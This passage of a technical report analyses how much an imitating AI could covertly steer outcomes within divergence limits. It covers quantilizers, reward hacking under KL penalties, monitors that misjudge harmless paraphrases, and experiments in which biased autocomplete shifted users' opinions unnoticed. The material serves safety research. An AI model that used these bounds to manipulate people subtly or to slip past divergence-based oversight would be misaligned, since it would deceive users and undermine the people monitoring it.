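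Learning is harder if the teacher reveals only the probability of the action taken. A student that practises on its own episodes may then need far more of them, because asking about its own choices may not reveal which actions the teacher prefers. Learning from the teacher's episodes, which show those preferences directly, can match the rate with full information. But this requires that no candidate student makes any episode more than a fixed number of times as likely as the teacher does. Liu and colleagues show that without such a limit, no method of this kind can guarantee that the reverse KL shrinks towards zero with more data, even if one candidate is a perfect copy of the teacher.

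For forward KL, Liu and colleagues cite a result by Xu and colleagues that ordinary log-loss training comes within a constant factor of the best candidate. That result requires the opposite assumption, that every student gives a reasonable probability to whatever the teacher does. Liu and colleagues consider their own condition more natural for a small student, which may reproduce only some of the teacher's behaviour.

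The condition is much less reassuring when the teacher is a person. A record of human behaviour contains actions but no probabilities, as with the travel agent who could not write hers down. If the teacher is the perfect clerk, who never writes a wrong number, any candidate that ever does so exceeds every limit on the ratio. The theorem guarantees a small reverse KL for her only if we assume beforehand that no candidate would depart from her behaviour, which is what a safety argument would need to establish.

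Liu and colleagues also find a flaw in common methods that train the student on its own output. These methods judge each candidate at the states that earlier students reached. In one construction, a nearly perfect candidate loses to a bad one because the bad one keeps visiting a state that the good one would rarely reach but would handle poorly. Their algorithm corrects this by giving less weight to states that a candidate would rarely reach.

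### Total variation and the best available action

A limit on total variation does not constrain an imitator more tightly when the demonstrator's habits are predictable. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that maximises some objective while keeping its total variation from a reference policy, measured over a whole future sequence of actions and observations, within a limit. They prove that any action the agent takes more often than the reference policy does is optimal for the objective.

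Suppose an agent that is doing as well as the budget allows has raised the probability of an action that is not optimal. It could move a small part of that increase to an optimal action, followed by optimal behaviour. Removing this probability reduces the total variation by the amount moved, and adding it elsewhere increases the total variation by at most the same amount, so the agent stays within the budget. But its expected result improves, which contradicts the assumption that it was already doing as well as it could.

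In the example with three funds, an AI allowed a total variation of 0.01 would move one percentage point of probability from the cautious fund to the risky one and leave the mixed fund alone. If forging the client's signature served the objective even better, the whole percentage point would go to forgery, even if the adviser had never forged anything and the reference policy were a perfect copy of her. Cohen and colleagues, who are concerned with objectives that would be dangerous if pursued as well as possible, see this as a reason to prefer KL.

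The argument for reverse KL is convincing for catastrophes, but total variation gives a tighter limit on slight bias in ordinary choices. A total variation of 0.01 allows the adviser's imitator only one extra recommendation in 100 letters, while a reverse KL of 0.01 allows seven. Limiting the shift in an even choice to one percentage point would require a reverse KL budget of 0.0002 nats (own arithmetic). Reverse KL is therefore the better measure if the main worry is a single unprecedented act, and total variation is better if it is many slightly skewed ordinary ones.

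### Quantilizers and the ratio cap

A ratio cap restrains both, and it has a well-known counterpart in AI safety. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. Taylor was responding to the problem of agents that maximise an incomplete objective, such as one that tries to make money on the stock market even if that causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a reference policy by how well they serve its objective and draws one at random from the top fraction. With a fraction of 0.1, it behaves like the reference policy on its best tenth of occasions.

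Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates the property that makes this attractive. If the fraction is t, the quantilizer takes any action at most 1/t times as often as the reference policy:

q(a) ≤ p(a) / t.

Actions above the cut-off have exactly this probability, actions below it have none, and an action that straddles it has a probability in between. The quantilizer also steers as well as possible under a cap of 1/t. The best strategy within the cap is to raise the best action to its limit, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to one, which gives the top fraction t. The cap of 1/0.99 in the table therefore lets an imitator discard only the least useful 1% of the demonstrator's behaviour.

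The cap applies to every side effect at once, including those that nobody has thought of. If the demonstrator's behaviour has an average hidden harm of k, and no action has a hidden benefit, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most k/t. Carey proves that no other strategy has a better worst-case guarantee under these conditions. The guarantee disappears if hidden benefits can be unlimited. Large benefits might then offset large harms in the demonstrator's average, while the quantilizer might select only the harmful actions. In that case, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

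Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a car earned reward for moving right, so an agent trained only on that reward parked on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. By the true measure of success, the quantilizers did better on all three tasks than agents trained only on the flawed reward. They clearly beat plain imitation on only one task, a hopping robot, and only with a fraction of 0.01.

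Any filter that chooses among N drafts satisfies a ratio cap of N. The chance that an output appears among 16 drafts is at most 16 times its chance of appearing in one, so the filter can't choose it more than 16 times as often as the reference policy would produce it. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on using such filters with models of human text, argues that as a quantilizer becomes more powerful than the underlying model, it becomes correspondingly less safe, because it selects less and less typical outputs, some of which may not resemble anything a human would do.

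The gap left by log loss adds to this worry. If a model of the clerk sends 1% of payments to the accomplice, a quantilizer that draws from the tenth of the model's actions that the accomplice would rank highest could send 10%. That would satisfy the ratio cap relative to the model but not relative to the clerk.

### A scale of divergences

Reverse KL and the ratio cap are two points on one scale, called Rényi divergence:

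D_α(q ‖ p) = [1 / (α − 1)] ln Σ q(a)^α p(a)^(1 − α).

The order α controls how heavily the measure counts large ratios. In the limit α = 1, it is reverse KL. At α = 2 it is ln(1 + chi-squared), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Taylor (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, proposed agents that maximise a score while keeping this divergence low, as a compromise between imitating people and pure maximisation. An infinite order produces a quantilizer, and an order of one produces the exponential reweighting derived earlier. According to a comment below the post, an order of zero is essentially plain maximisation, because an agent can put almost all its probability on the best action without raising the divergence if it leaves a little on every action in the reference policy.

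For a perfectly predictable demonstrator, the dividing line is at α = 1. At that order and above, any new action makes the divergence infinite. Below it, a budget of B allows new actions with a probability of

1 − exp[−B(1 − α)/α].

With a divergence budget of B = 0.01, the imitator can give behaviour that humans never show a total probability of up to 0.1% at order 0.9, 1.0% at order 0.5 and 8.6% at order 0.1 (own arithmetic). The first premise of the claim about entropy is that a budget limits how far an imitator can reweight existing behaviour. This is therefore true only at order one and above, because below order one the imitator can also add new behaviour.

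Strict orders of divergence make it harder for an AI to succeed at a task, which Taylor illustrates with a Sudoku. A human and an AI can both solve the puzzle, but the AI can't solve it the way the human does, so a model trained to imitate the human usually fails. A quantilizer based on that model will also tend to fail unless its fraction is tiny, because the model rarely succeeds. A lower order makes success easier, but gives little assurance that the AI will solve the puzzle as a person would.

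### Chi-squared and rare, expensive actions

Chi-squared gives the cleanest connection between influence and the spread of the demonstrator's outcomes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that a sum of products is at most the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. With f(a) for the outcome of an action, and μ and σ for its average and spread under the demonstrator,

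influence = Σ [f(a) − μ] [q(a) − p(a)]

= Σ {√p(a) [f(a) − μ]} × {[q(a) − p(a)] / √p(a)}

≤ σ √(chi-squared).

The squares of the first factor add up to the variance σ², and the squares of the second add up to chi-squared. The imitator reaches the limit exactly if it multiplies each probability by 1 + c[f(a) − μ], where c is a number that leaves no probability negative. Unlike the square-root law for reverse KL, this limit needs no approximation and assumes nothing about the tails beyond a finite variance.

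This makes a large difference for extremely rare actions with extreme consequences. Suppose the demonstrator does something worth a million dollars to the steerer once in 10^18 times, and nothing else she does matters to him. The outcome spread is a tenth of a cent. A chi-squared budget of 0.01 allows an expected gain of a hundredth of a cent, but the same reverse KL budget allows about $310, because the imitator can take the action in roughly one case out of 3,200 (own arithmetic). *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a paper on reward errors in language models, proves that if the errors have heavy tails, some policies obtain arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

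Laidlaw and colleagues want to prevent reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a proxy for the real goal but does worse by the goal itself. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy. They prove that, with each gain measured in units of its own spread,

true gain ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)].

If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.5 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.01, the proxy can rise by at most 0.1 standard deviations, and any rise above 0.087 guarantees that the true reward has improved too (own arithmetic). The result concerns a goal the developer cares about, but the inequality also applies to an outcome someone else wants to shift.

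One study compared chi-squared and KL penalties in five simulated settings. In the setting with a language model, the best chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94, and the best KL penalty gave 16.81. The base model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered that to 9.16. The 0.13 advantage of chi-squared over KL is about half the standard deviation between KL runs, which was 0.27.

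Whether the penalty compared only actions or also the states a policy reached often mattered more than which formula it used. In a simulated diabetes task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step stayed close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. With either formula, penalizing differences in actions alone produced policies that did no better than the base policy. When Laidlaw and colleagues applied the penalties to the states a policy reached and the actions it took there, both formulas cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third.

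## Variety of wording and variety of consequences

The chi-squared limit and the square-root law both depend on the outcome spread σ rather than on entropy, although the claim's third premise is that entropy measures the variation an imitator can exploit. Low entropy implies a small spread if the stakes are limited, but the spread can be zero even when entropy is high.

### Why low entropy limits influence

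If the outcome f(a) lies between 0 and 1, like the chance that a client buys the riskier fund, its variance can't exceed the demonstrator's entropy H in nats.

1. Let a* be the demonstrator's likeliest action. It has the smallest surprise, −ln p(a*), and entropy is the average surprise, so −ln p(a*) ≤ H. The likeliest action therefore has a probability of at least e^−H.
2. All the other actions together have a probability of at most 1 − e^−H, which is never more than H.
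3. The variance is no greater than the average squared distance of the outcome from any fixed number, such as f(a*). That distance is zero when the demonstrator takes a* and at most one when she does anything else. So σ² ≤ 1 − e^−H ≤ H.

The first step also follows from a general result. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, prove that Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases. They write the Rényi entropy of a choice among n actions as ln n minus the Rényi divergence of that choice from a uniform one, so the entropy never increases with the order. Rényi entropy is ordinary entropy at order one and −ln p(a*) at infinite order, so −ln p(a*) can't exceed the ordinary entropy.

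A slightly longer argument lowers the ceiling on the variance from H to about 0.36H. For given probabilities, the variance is greatest when every action has an outcome of exactly 0 or 1. The outcome is then a yes-or-no event with probability P and variance P(1 − P). The entropy of such an event is at least 4 ln 2 (about 2.77) times its variance, and it can't exceed H, the entropy of the actions that produce it, so the variance is at most H/(4 ln 2), or about 0.36H. A fair coin flip reaches this ceiling exactly.

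The clerk who gets one account number in 1,000 wrong has an entropy of 0.012 nats, so the variance of any outcome between 0 and 1 is at most 0.0044. With a chi-squared budget of 0.01, an imitator could move any such outcome by at most 0.7 percentage points. For the share of wrong numbers, the actual maximum is 0.3 points. An imitator of the adviser who chooses evenly between two funds could move the share of choices going to one fund by up to five points (own arithmetic).

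Reverse KL gives weaker protection against shifts in rare actions. With a budget of 0.01 nats, an imitator can raise the probability of the one-in-1,000 option by up to 0.7 percentage points. That maximum drops to 0.1 points only if the demonstrator's entropy falls by a factor of 25,000, from 0.0079 nats to about 0.0000003 (own arithmetic). Low entropy still limits influence, but the limit becomes very tight only when the demonstrator is extremely predictable.

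### Paraphrases, loans and an emergency stop

Varied wording doesn't by itself give an imitator influence. An adviser might have 1,000 equally likely ways of telling clients that past returns don't guarantee future ones. If clients react to all of them in the same way, the outcome spread is zero and the imitator has no influence, whatever its divergence budget. An imitator that always used the same version would have a reverse KL of 6.9 nats, nearly 700 times the 0.01 nats in the earlier examples, without changing how clients react.

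Real paraphrases probably differ a little in their effects. If a client's chance of buying the riskier fund varies evenly between 49.5% and 50.5% across versions, the outcome spread is 0.29 percentage points, and 0.01 nats allows an influence of 0.04 points. Always using the most persuasive version would use the full 6.9 nats and raise sales by only half a point (own arithmetic).

A loan officer might approve half of the applications in a borderline group. Her choice has only a tenth of the entropy of the paraphrases, but an imitator with a budget of 0.01 nats could shift the approval rate to 57% or 43%. If she also explains each decision in one of 1,000 equally likely wordings that make no difference to anyone, the entropy of her behaviour rises from 0.69 to 7.6 nats, but the imitator's possible influence on approvals stays the same.

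The stakes matter too. An operator at a chemical plant presses the emergency stop once in every 1,000 times she sees an ambiguous warning light. The table uses an assumed cost to the plant of $10 million per unnecessary stop and an assumed value to the applicant of $10,000 per loan (own arithmetic).

| Choice | Entropy (nats) | Outcome spread | Largest influence for 0.01 nats of reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
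| 1,000 paraphrases with the same effect | 6.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Borderline loan | 0.69 | $5,000 | $700 per application |
| Emergency stop | 0.0079 | $316,000 | $72,000 per warning |

The order by influence is the reverse of the order by entropy. This is consistent with the ceiling on variance, which applies to outcomes between 0 and 1. If the best and worst outcomes differ by R dollars, the ceiling becomes 0.36R²H, so low entropy is reassuring only to the extent that someone can put a limit on the stakes.

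An imitator could also press the stop too rarely. Never pressing it has a reverse KL of 0.001 nats, because the imitator then always does what the operator does 999 times out of 1,000. This lowers the frequency of stops by only 0.1 percentage points, but could matter a great deal if a stop sometimes prevents an explosion. These figures all assume that the occasions look alike to the operator. If she always presses the stop when she sees a gas leak, her entropy on those occasions is zero, and an imitator that ever failed to press it then would have an infinite reverse KL. One that never pressed it would have an infinite forward KL too.

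If the stakes are unlimited, an AI can have enormous influence even within a tiny reverse KL budget. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves this for heavy-tailed outcomes, for which the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The proof raises the probability of an outcome above a high threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average. For a given c, the divergence gets smaller as the threshold rises.

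Suppose the probability of a loss above t dollars is 1/t². Raising the chance of a loss above $1,000 from one in a million to one in 1,000 adds about $2 to the expected loss and produces a divergence of 0.006 nats. Raising the chance of a loss above $1 million from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about $2, but the divergence is only 0.000013 nats (own arithmetic).

A second theorem in the same paper shows that this can't happen with light tails, where the possible shift shrinks to zero along with the divergence. A system with finitely many possible outputs can't strictly have a heavy-tailed outcome, as a footnote in the paper states. But the distribution can be close to heavy-tailed over the range that matters, and for an emergency stop that range may be very wide.

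### Divergence that never reaches the outcome

The paraphrases are an example of a general rule called the data-processing inequality. In the plain wording of *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017), transforming data can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions. Here the data are the imitator's actions, and the transformation is whatever turns an action into an outcome, such as a client reading a letter and making a decision. If that process treats the imitator's letters like the adviser's,

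KL(imitator's outcomes ‖ demonstrator's outcomes) ≤ KL(imitator's actions ‖ demonstrator's actions).

The process can involve chance, since different clients may react differently to the same letter. Van Erven and Harremoës give the inequality for every order of Rényi divergence from zero to infinity, so it covers both the ratio cap and reverse KL. It also holds for total variation and forward KL.

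If each action leads to one definite outcome, we can calculate exactly how much divergence is lost. The probability of an action is the probability of its outcome o multiplied by the probability of that action given the outcome. Taking logarithms splits the divergence into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(outcomes) + Σ q(o) KL(q(a | o) ‖ p(a | o)).

The first part measures how often the imitator produces each outcome. The second part measures differences in how it produces the same outcome, and these differences do not add to its influence.

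Suppose that the adviser recommends each of two funds half the time, in 1,000 equally likely wordings per fund. One imitator recommends the riskier fund in 57.1% of its letters but words each recommendation as she does. Its divergence from her is 0.01 nats, all of it due to the change in how often it recommends each fund. A second imitator recommends the funds equally often but uses only half of her wordings for each. Its divergence is 0.69 nats, 69 times as large, but it has no influence on the choice of fund (own arithmetic). A monitor that measured only the divergence between texts would rank the harmless second imitator as much worse than the first.

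Unusual text can add a lot of divergence for little reward, even when it is designed to score well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* describes a search for token sequences that would score highly on a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will like an answer. The best sequence found was so improbable under the chat model Llama 2 that using it in 1% of answers would add 13.35 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Favouring the model's better ordinary answers would raise the reward far more for the same divergence.

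The inequality makes a divergence budget on text a safe limit but often a very loose one. A developer could instead set the budget on outcomes, such as the fund recommended or the loan decision. This would let an imitator have its own style while tightly limiting its influence. But it would protect only the outcomes the developer had thought to measure, whereas a budget on text covers every outcome that depends on the text.

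### Entropy over meanings

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced a measure of uncertainty in language models that ignores variety of wording. The method samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, which it defines as each implying the other. It then adds up the probabilities in each group and calculates the entropy of the groups. By this measure, the adviser's 1,000 paraphrases have an entropy of zero, while her choice between two funds still has 0.69 nats.

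In practice, it is difficult to decide which answers mean the same thing. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested the usual automatic tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A general-purpose sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers for comparison, gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs made up of a correct answer and a copy with only the key fact changed. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another gave only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence about the capital of France.

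In the adviser's case, the first kind of error would group letters for the cautious fund with letters for the risky one, hiding the choice that matters. The second would separate harmless paraphrases and make her seem more variable than she is. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to focus on the fact that answers the question, which improved the results in 120 of 126 comparisons. The best version averaged 0.76 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.68 for the strongest earlier method. It is still far from a reliable measure of which differences matter.

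Even a perfect measure of factual meaning might miss some steering. If every investor in a fund either gained or lost, "nine in ten investors made money" and "one in ten investors lost money" state the same fact, but a reader may react to them differently. An encoder that captures only the facts would group them together. Finding the outcome spread requires measuring how readers respond.

### Do acceptable phrasings change minds?

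Some research suggests that style alone has limited effects. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale compared arguments for and against proposals on a range of UK political issues. The arguments used different rhetorical elements, such as metaphors, moral appeals and personal attacks. On average, the elements differed only modestly in persuasiveness. But an imitator could choose among individual arguments, which can differ much more than these averages.

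Language models also change framing without being told to. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) examined summaries of product reviews and media interviews. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and a small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. These percentages describe the summaries, not the decisions of people who read them.

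The best direct evidence that an AI's choice of text can change people's opinions comes from experiments with autocomplete. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early one, in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those who had a biased writing assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. They were also significantly more likely to say afterwards that they held its opinion.

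A larger study followed in *Science Advances*. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, as Dolan describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing tab. A third read the AI's arguments as a fixed list before writing.

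On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group. The fixed list had a weaker effect, which suggests that something about writing with the assistant added to the influence of the arguments themselves. An earlier abstract of the study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, reports that the opinions people expressed in their essays also moved towards the AI's position.

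About 30% of the participants in the first experiment accepted no suggestions. Dolan writes that even their attitudes shifted, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* also reports a shift in people who used none of the suggested text. Williams-Ceci's statement to Dolan is more ambiguous. She says that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, which could mean only that the whole group's average shifted. She concludes only that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes.

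The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance, so they could measure how much each person's opinion changed. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, and the suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, while the control group showed no such shift.

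Roughly three-quarters of participants who had the AI's help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most denied that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. So the influence was hidden from users, though an observer with the complete record of suggestions would have found it much easier to detect.

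Half a point is a large effect for a few short suggestions, and it shows that ordinary-looking text can have a considerable outcome spread. But the suggestions differed in much more than wording. When one participant began a sentence about the death penalty with "In my view", the assistant supplied both a position and an argument, suggesting that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The result is therefore strong evidence about choices between acceptable arguments but weak evidence about choices between paraphrases.

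The experiments don't show how long the shift lasts or why it happens. Williams-Ceci mentions several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the AI's arguments easier to recall.

A bigger gap for the claim about imitators is that the researchers biased the assistant deliberately and didn't measure how far its suggestions diverged from human writing. If people would argue for each side half the time, the data-processing inequality implies that an assistant that always argues for one side has a reverse KL of at least 0.69 nats per essay, however naturally it writes. With a budget of 0.01 nats per essay, it could argue for that side in at most 57% of essays. If suggestions for either side move attitudes half a point towards that side, the average shift would then be about 0.07 points (own arithmetic). Mor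 Naaman, one of the researchers, told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could flip an election, so a shift this small could still matter if millions of people used the same assistant.

Bias can have an effect even when it isn't deliberate. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated assistant, points out that even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which framings, examples and arguments to present. People also seem to accept much of what an AI writes for them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 adults in the UK gave their opinions on political propositions, and an AI wrote a paragraph based on each person's rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The researchers asked them to edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, but they changed it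 only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Some may have left it alone because it was accurate. Even so, if the assistant had several acceptable paragraphs to choose from, its choice would often have determined the final text.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues also didn't vary entropy, so their results can't show whether an imitator has more influence where people's behaviour is more varied. A direct test could start with a large set of letters that human advisers had written for the same client. Researchers would randomly assign many readers to each letter and record which fund each reader chose. The outcome spread would be the variation in average choices between letters, minus the variation expected by chance. Repeating this for tasks with different entropies would show how closely entropy and outcome spread are related.

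## How small choices add up in a long text

The calculations so far treat a letter of advice as a single action, but its writer makes many smaller choices, such as which argument comes first or whether a fund "could" or "might" lose money. Each choice may affect the reader very little. Their combined effect depends on how entropy, divergence and influence add up over the text.

### The chain rule

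A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the entropy of a text is the sum of the expected entropies of its successive choices:

H(text) = Σ E[H(next choice | earlier choices)].

The chain rule gives the entropy of a text as the sum of the entropies of its choices, each averaged over the choices that came before it. Suppose an adviser opens half of her letters with the risks and half with the returns. After the risks she always closes with a warning, and after the returns she picks one of two closings by coin toss. The opening has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The closing has 0.69 nats in half of the letters and none in the others, or 0.35 on average, so the whole letter has 1.04 nats (own arithmetic).

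Divergence adds up in the same way. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states the rule, which compares two writers on their first choice, then on their second choice given the first, and so on:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ E_q[KL(q(next choice | earlier choices) ‖ p(next choice | earlier choices))].

Reverse KL averages over the texts that the imitator writes. If the imitator opens with the returns in 60% of its letters, and in those letters favours one closing by 60 to 40, the opening contributes 0.020 nats and the closing contributes 0.6 × 0.020 = 0.012 nats. The total is 0.032 nats per letter (own arithmetic).

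*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the KL divergence of a whole text is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Developers use this rule when they train a language model with a KL penalty. Forward KL adds up in the same way, except that the expectation is taken over the demonstrator's texts. An imitator with an excess log loss of 0.01 nats per token therefore has a forward KL of 3 nats over a 300-token letter (own arithmetic).

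### Two hundred open choices

Suppose a letter contains 200 open choices of wording. The adviser makes each one by coin toss, and each moves the reader's opinion of the riskier fund up or down by 0.1 points. (Real wording may have less effect, or none.) On average, her letters leave readers' opinions unchanged. An AI imitating her can diverge from her by a total of 2 nats of reverse KL, which it spreads evenly across the 200 choices.

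1. Each choice gets 2/200 = 0.01 nats.
2. With 0.01 nats, the imitator can raise the probability of the favourable wording from 50% to 57.1%.
3. The expected effect of each choice is then 0.571 × 0.1 − 0.429 × 0.1, or 0.014 points.
4. Over 200 choices, this adds up to about 2.8 points.

The square-root law gives the same answer. The variances of independent choices add up, so the outcome spread of the whole letter is 0.1 × √200 = 1.41 points, and the influence is 1.41 × √(2 × 2) = 2.8 points.

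If only five choices are open, each gets 0.4 nats, which raises the probability of the favourable wording to 91%. The total influence is then only about 0.4 points. The limit is 0.5 points, which the imitator would reach by choosing the favourable wording every time, at a total divergence of 3.5 nats.

Spreading the budget evenly is the best strategy here. Exponential reweighting multiplies the probability of a letter by exp(λf), and if f is a sum of separate effects, this splits into one factor per choice, all with the same λ. An imitator that instead used its 2 nats to force as many of the 200 choices as possible could fix two and almost fix a third, which would move the reader by only 0.3 points (own arithmetic throughout).

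The general rule follows from the outcome spread. If a text has n independent choices, each with a spread of s, the spread of the whole text is s√n. For small pushes,

influence ≈ s√(2nB) with a total budget of B,

influence ≈ ns√(2b) with a budget of b for each choice.

Influence therefore grows with the square root of the number of open choices if the total budget is fixed, and in proportion to that number if the budget per choice is fixed. The table gives this report's own calculations, which apply both rules to letters like the adviser's.

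| Open choices | Entropy (nats) | Influence with 2 nats per letter (points) | Influence with 0.01 nats per choice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 35 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 200 | 139 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 800 | 555 | 5.7 | 11.3 |

Both kinds of budget occur in practice. The experiment with the simulated teacher capped the total divergence over a whole conversation, so a longer conversation would have allowed less divergence per token. The mismatch that remains after training on log loss is an average per token, so the total grows with the length of the text.

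The claim about entropy holds up well in this example. Each additional choice adds the same amount of entropy and the same variance, so more entropy always means more room for steering. But under a fixed total budget, that room does not grow in proportion to entropy. The letter with 200 open choices has 40 times the entropy of the letter with five but allows only seven times the influence.

A related limit applies even if the effects are unequal or don't simply add up. It builds on the earlier limit of R√(KL/2) for a single choice, known as Pinsker's inequality. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015) credits Katalin Marton with the insight that inequalities of this type extend to many independent choices. The theorem in *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding (Second Edition)*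 (2012) implies that if changing any one choice alters the outcome by at most d, then

|influence| ≤ d√(nB/2).

In the adviser's letter, d is 0.2 points, because each choice can move the reader up or down by 0.1. The limit is 0.2 × √200 = 2.83 points, almost exactly what the even lean achieves (own arithmetic). The theorem assumes that the demonstrator's choices are independent, but the imitator can coordinate its own choices in any way.

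### When choices depend on one another

A writer's choices are rarely independent, since someone who opens a letter cheerfully will probably continue in that tone. If each pair of choices has a correlation of ρ, the outcome spread becomes

s√(n[1 + (n − 1)ρ]).

Even a correlation of 0.01 between choices raises the spread of the 200-choice letter from 1.41 to 2.4 points. By the square-root law, a budget of 2 nats would then move the reader by about 4.9 points instead of 2.8 (own arithmetic). With any fixed positive correlation, the spread of a very long text and the influence that a small total budget allows both grow in proportion to the number of choices, n, rather than √n.

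If the adviser tosses one coin to decide whether the whole letter is optimistic or cautious, the letter has only 0.69 nats of entropy but moves the reader 20 points in one direction or the other. An imitator then needs 0.01 nats of reverse KL to move the average reader by 2.8 points, a shift that takes 2 nats if the choices are independent. If she instead balances every favourable wording with an unfavourable one, and tosses a coin only to decide which of each pair comes first, the letter has 69 nats of entropy but no outcome spread. No finite budget of reverse KL would then let an imitator move the reader at all (own arithmetic).

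The chain rule explains why the optimistic letter is so easy to exploit. Once the imitator has written an optimistic opening, it can continue exactly as the adviser would have, and every later term in the divergence is zero. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) gives a formula for training with a KL penalty that reflects how later terms depend on the earlier text. One part measures how training changes the divergence at each token, and the other measures how it changes the probability of reaching each text.

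Researchers have looked for such turning points in the reasoning that language models write before answering a question. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens in this reasoning have high entropy, and calls them "forking tokens" because they often lead to different branches. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) finds that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy. If letters resembled these texts, a letter would need at least 500 tokens to contain 200 open choices (own arithmetic).

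But high entropy doesn't show that a token changes what follows. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help to plan the reasoning, and many of the others only vary the phrasing or the calculation. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares several studies of high-entropy tokens and finds no consensus on whether they mark real forks in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty.

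In practice, training doesn't spread divergence evenly either. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and finds almost no divergence at the vast majority of tokens. Where the models differed most, the trained model mostly preferred tokens that the original had already ranked highly. This supports the view that training reweights existing options, but the reweighting is strong at a few tokens rather than slight at hundreds. The training rewarded correct answers, so a model trained to persuade might spread its divergence differently.

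### How open is real text?

To measure how many choices a language model has as it writes, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used the branching factor:

branching factor = exp(H/N),

where H is the entropy of the text and N is its length in tokens. Like exp(H) in Cui and colleagues' fit, it is the effective number of next tokens. A 500-token letter with 200 even choices and no other freedom has a branching factor of 1.32 (own arithmetic).

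Yang and colleagues compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences. They mainly used the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. At the start of an output, the branching factor was about 12 for base models and 1.2 for aligned models (2.5 and 0.18 nats per token). Over whole outputs, the base models' branching factor was typically two to five times that of the aligned models. If influence depended only on the number of open choices, and that number were proportional to entropy, a drop in branching factor from 12 to 1.2 would cut the influence available for a fixed total budget to about a quarter (own arithmetic).

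The branching factor usually falls as a text continues, in both base and aligned models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of a model's output with random ones. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again as the model continued from its own words. They conclude that models tend to narrow their own later choices, and that alignment makes the range smaller from the start. In another test, they made a reasoning model rewrite its answers from the 25th or the 200th token, and its accuracy dropped substantially in both cases. A model that steers through its wording may therefore have the most room to do so near the beginning, before its earlier words have narrowed its options.

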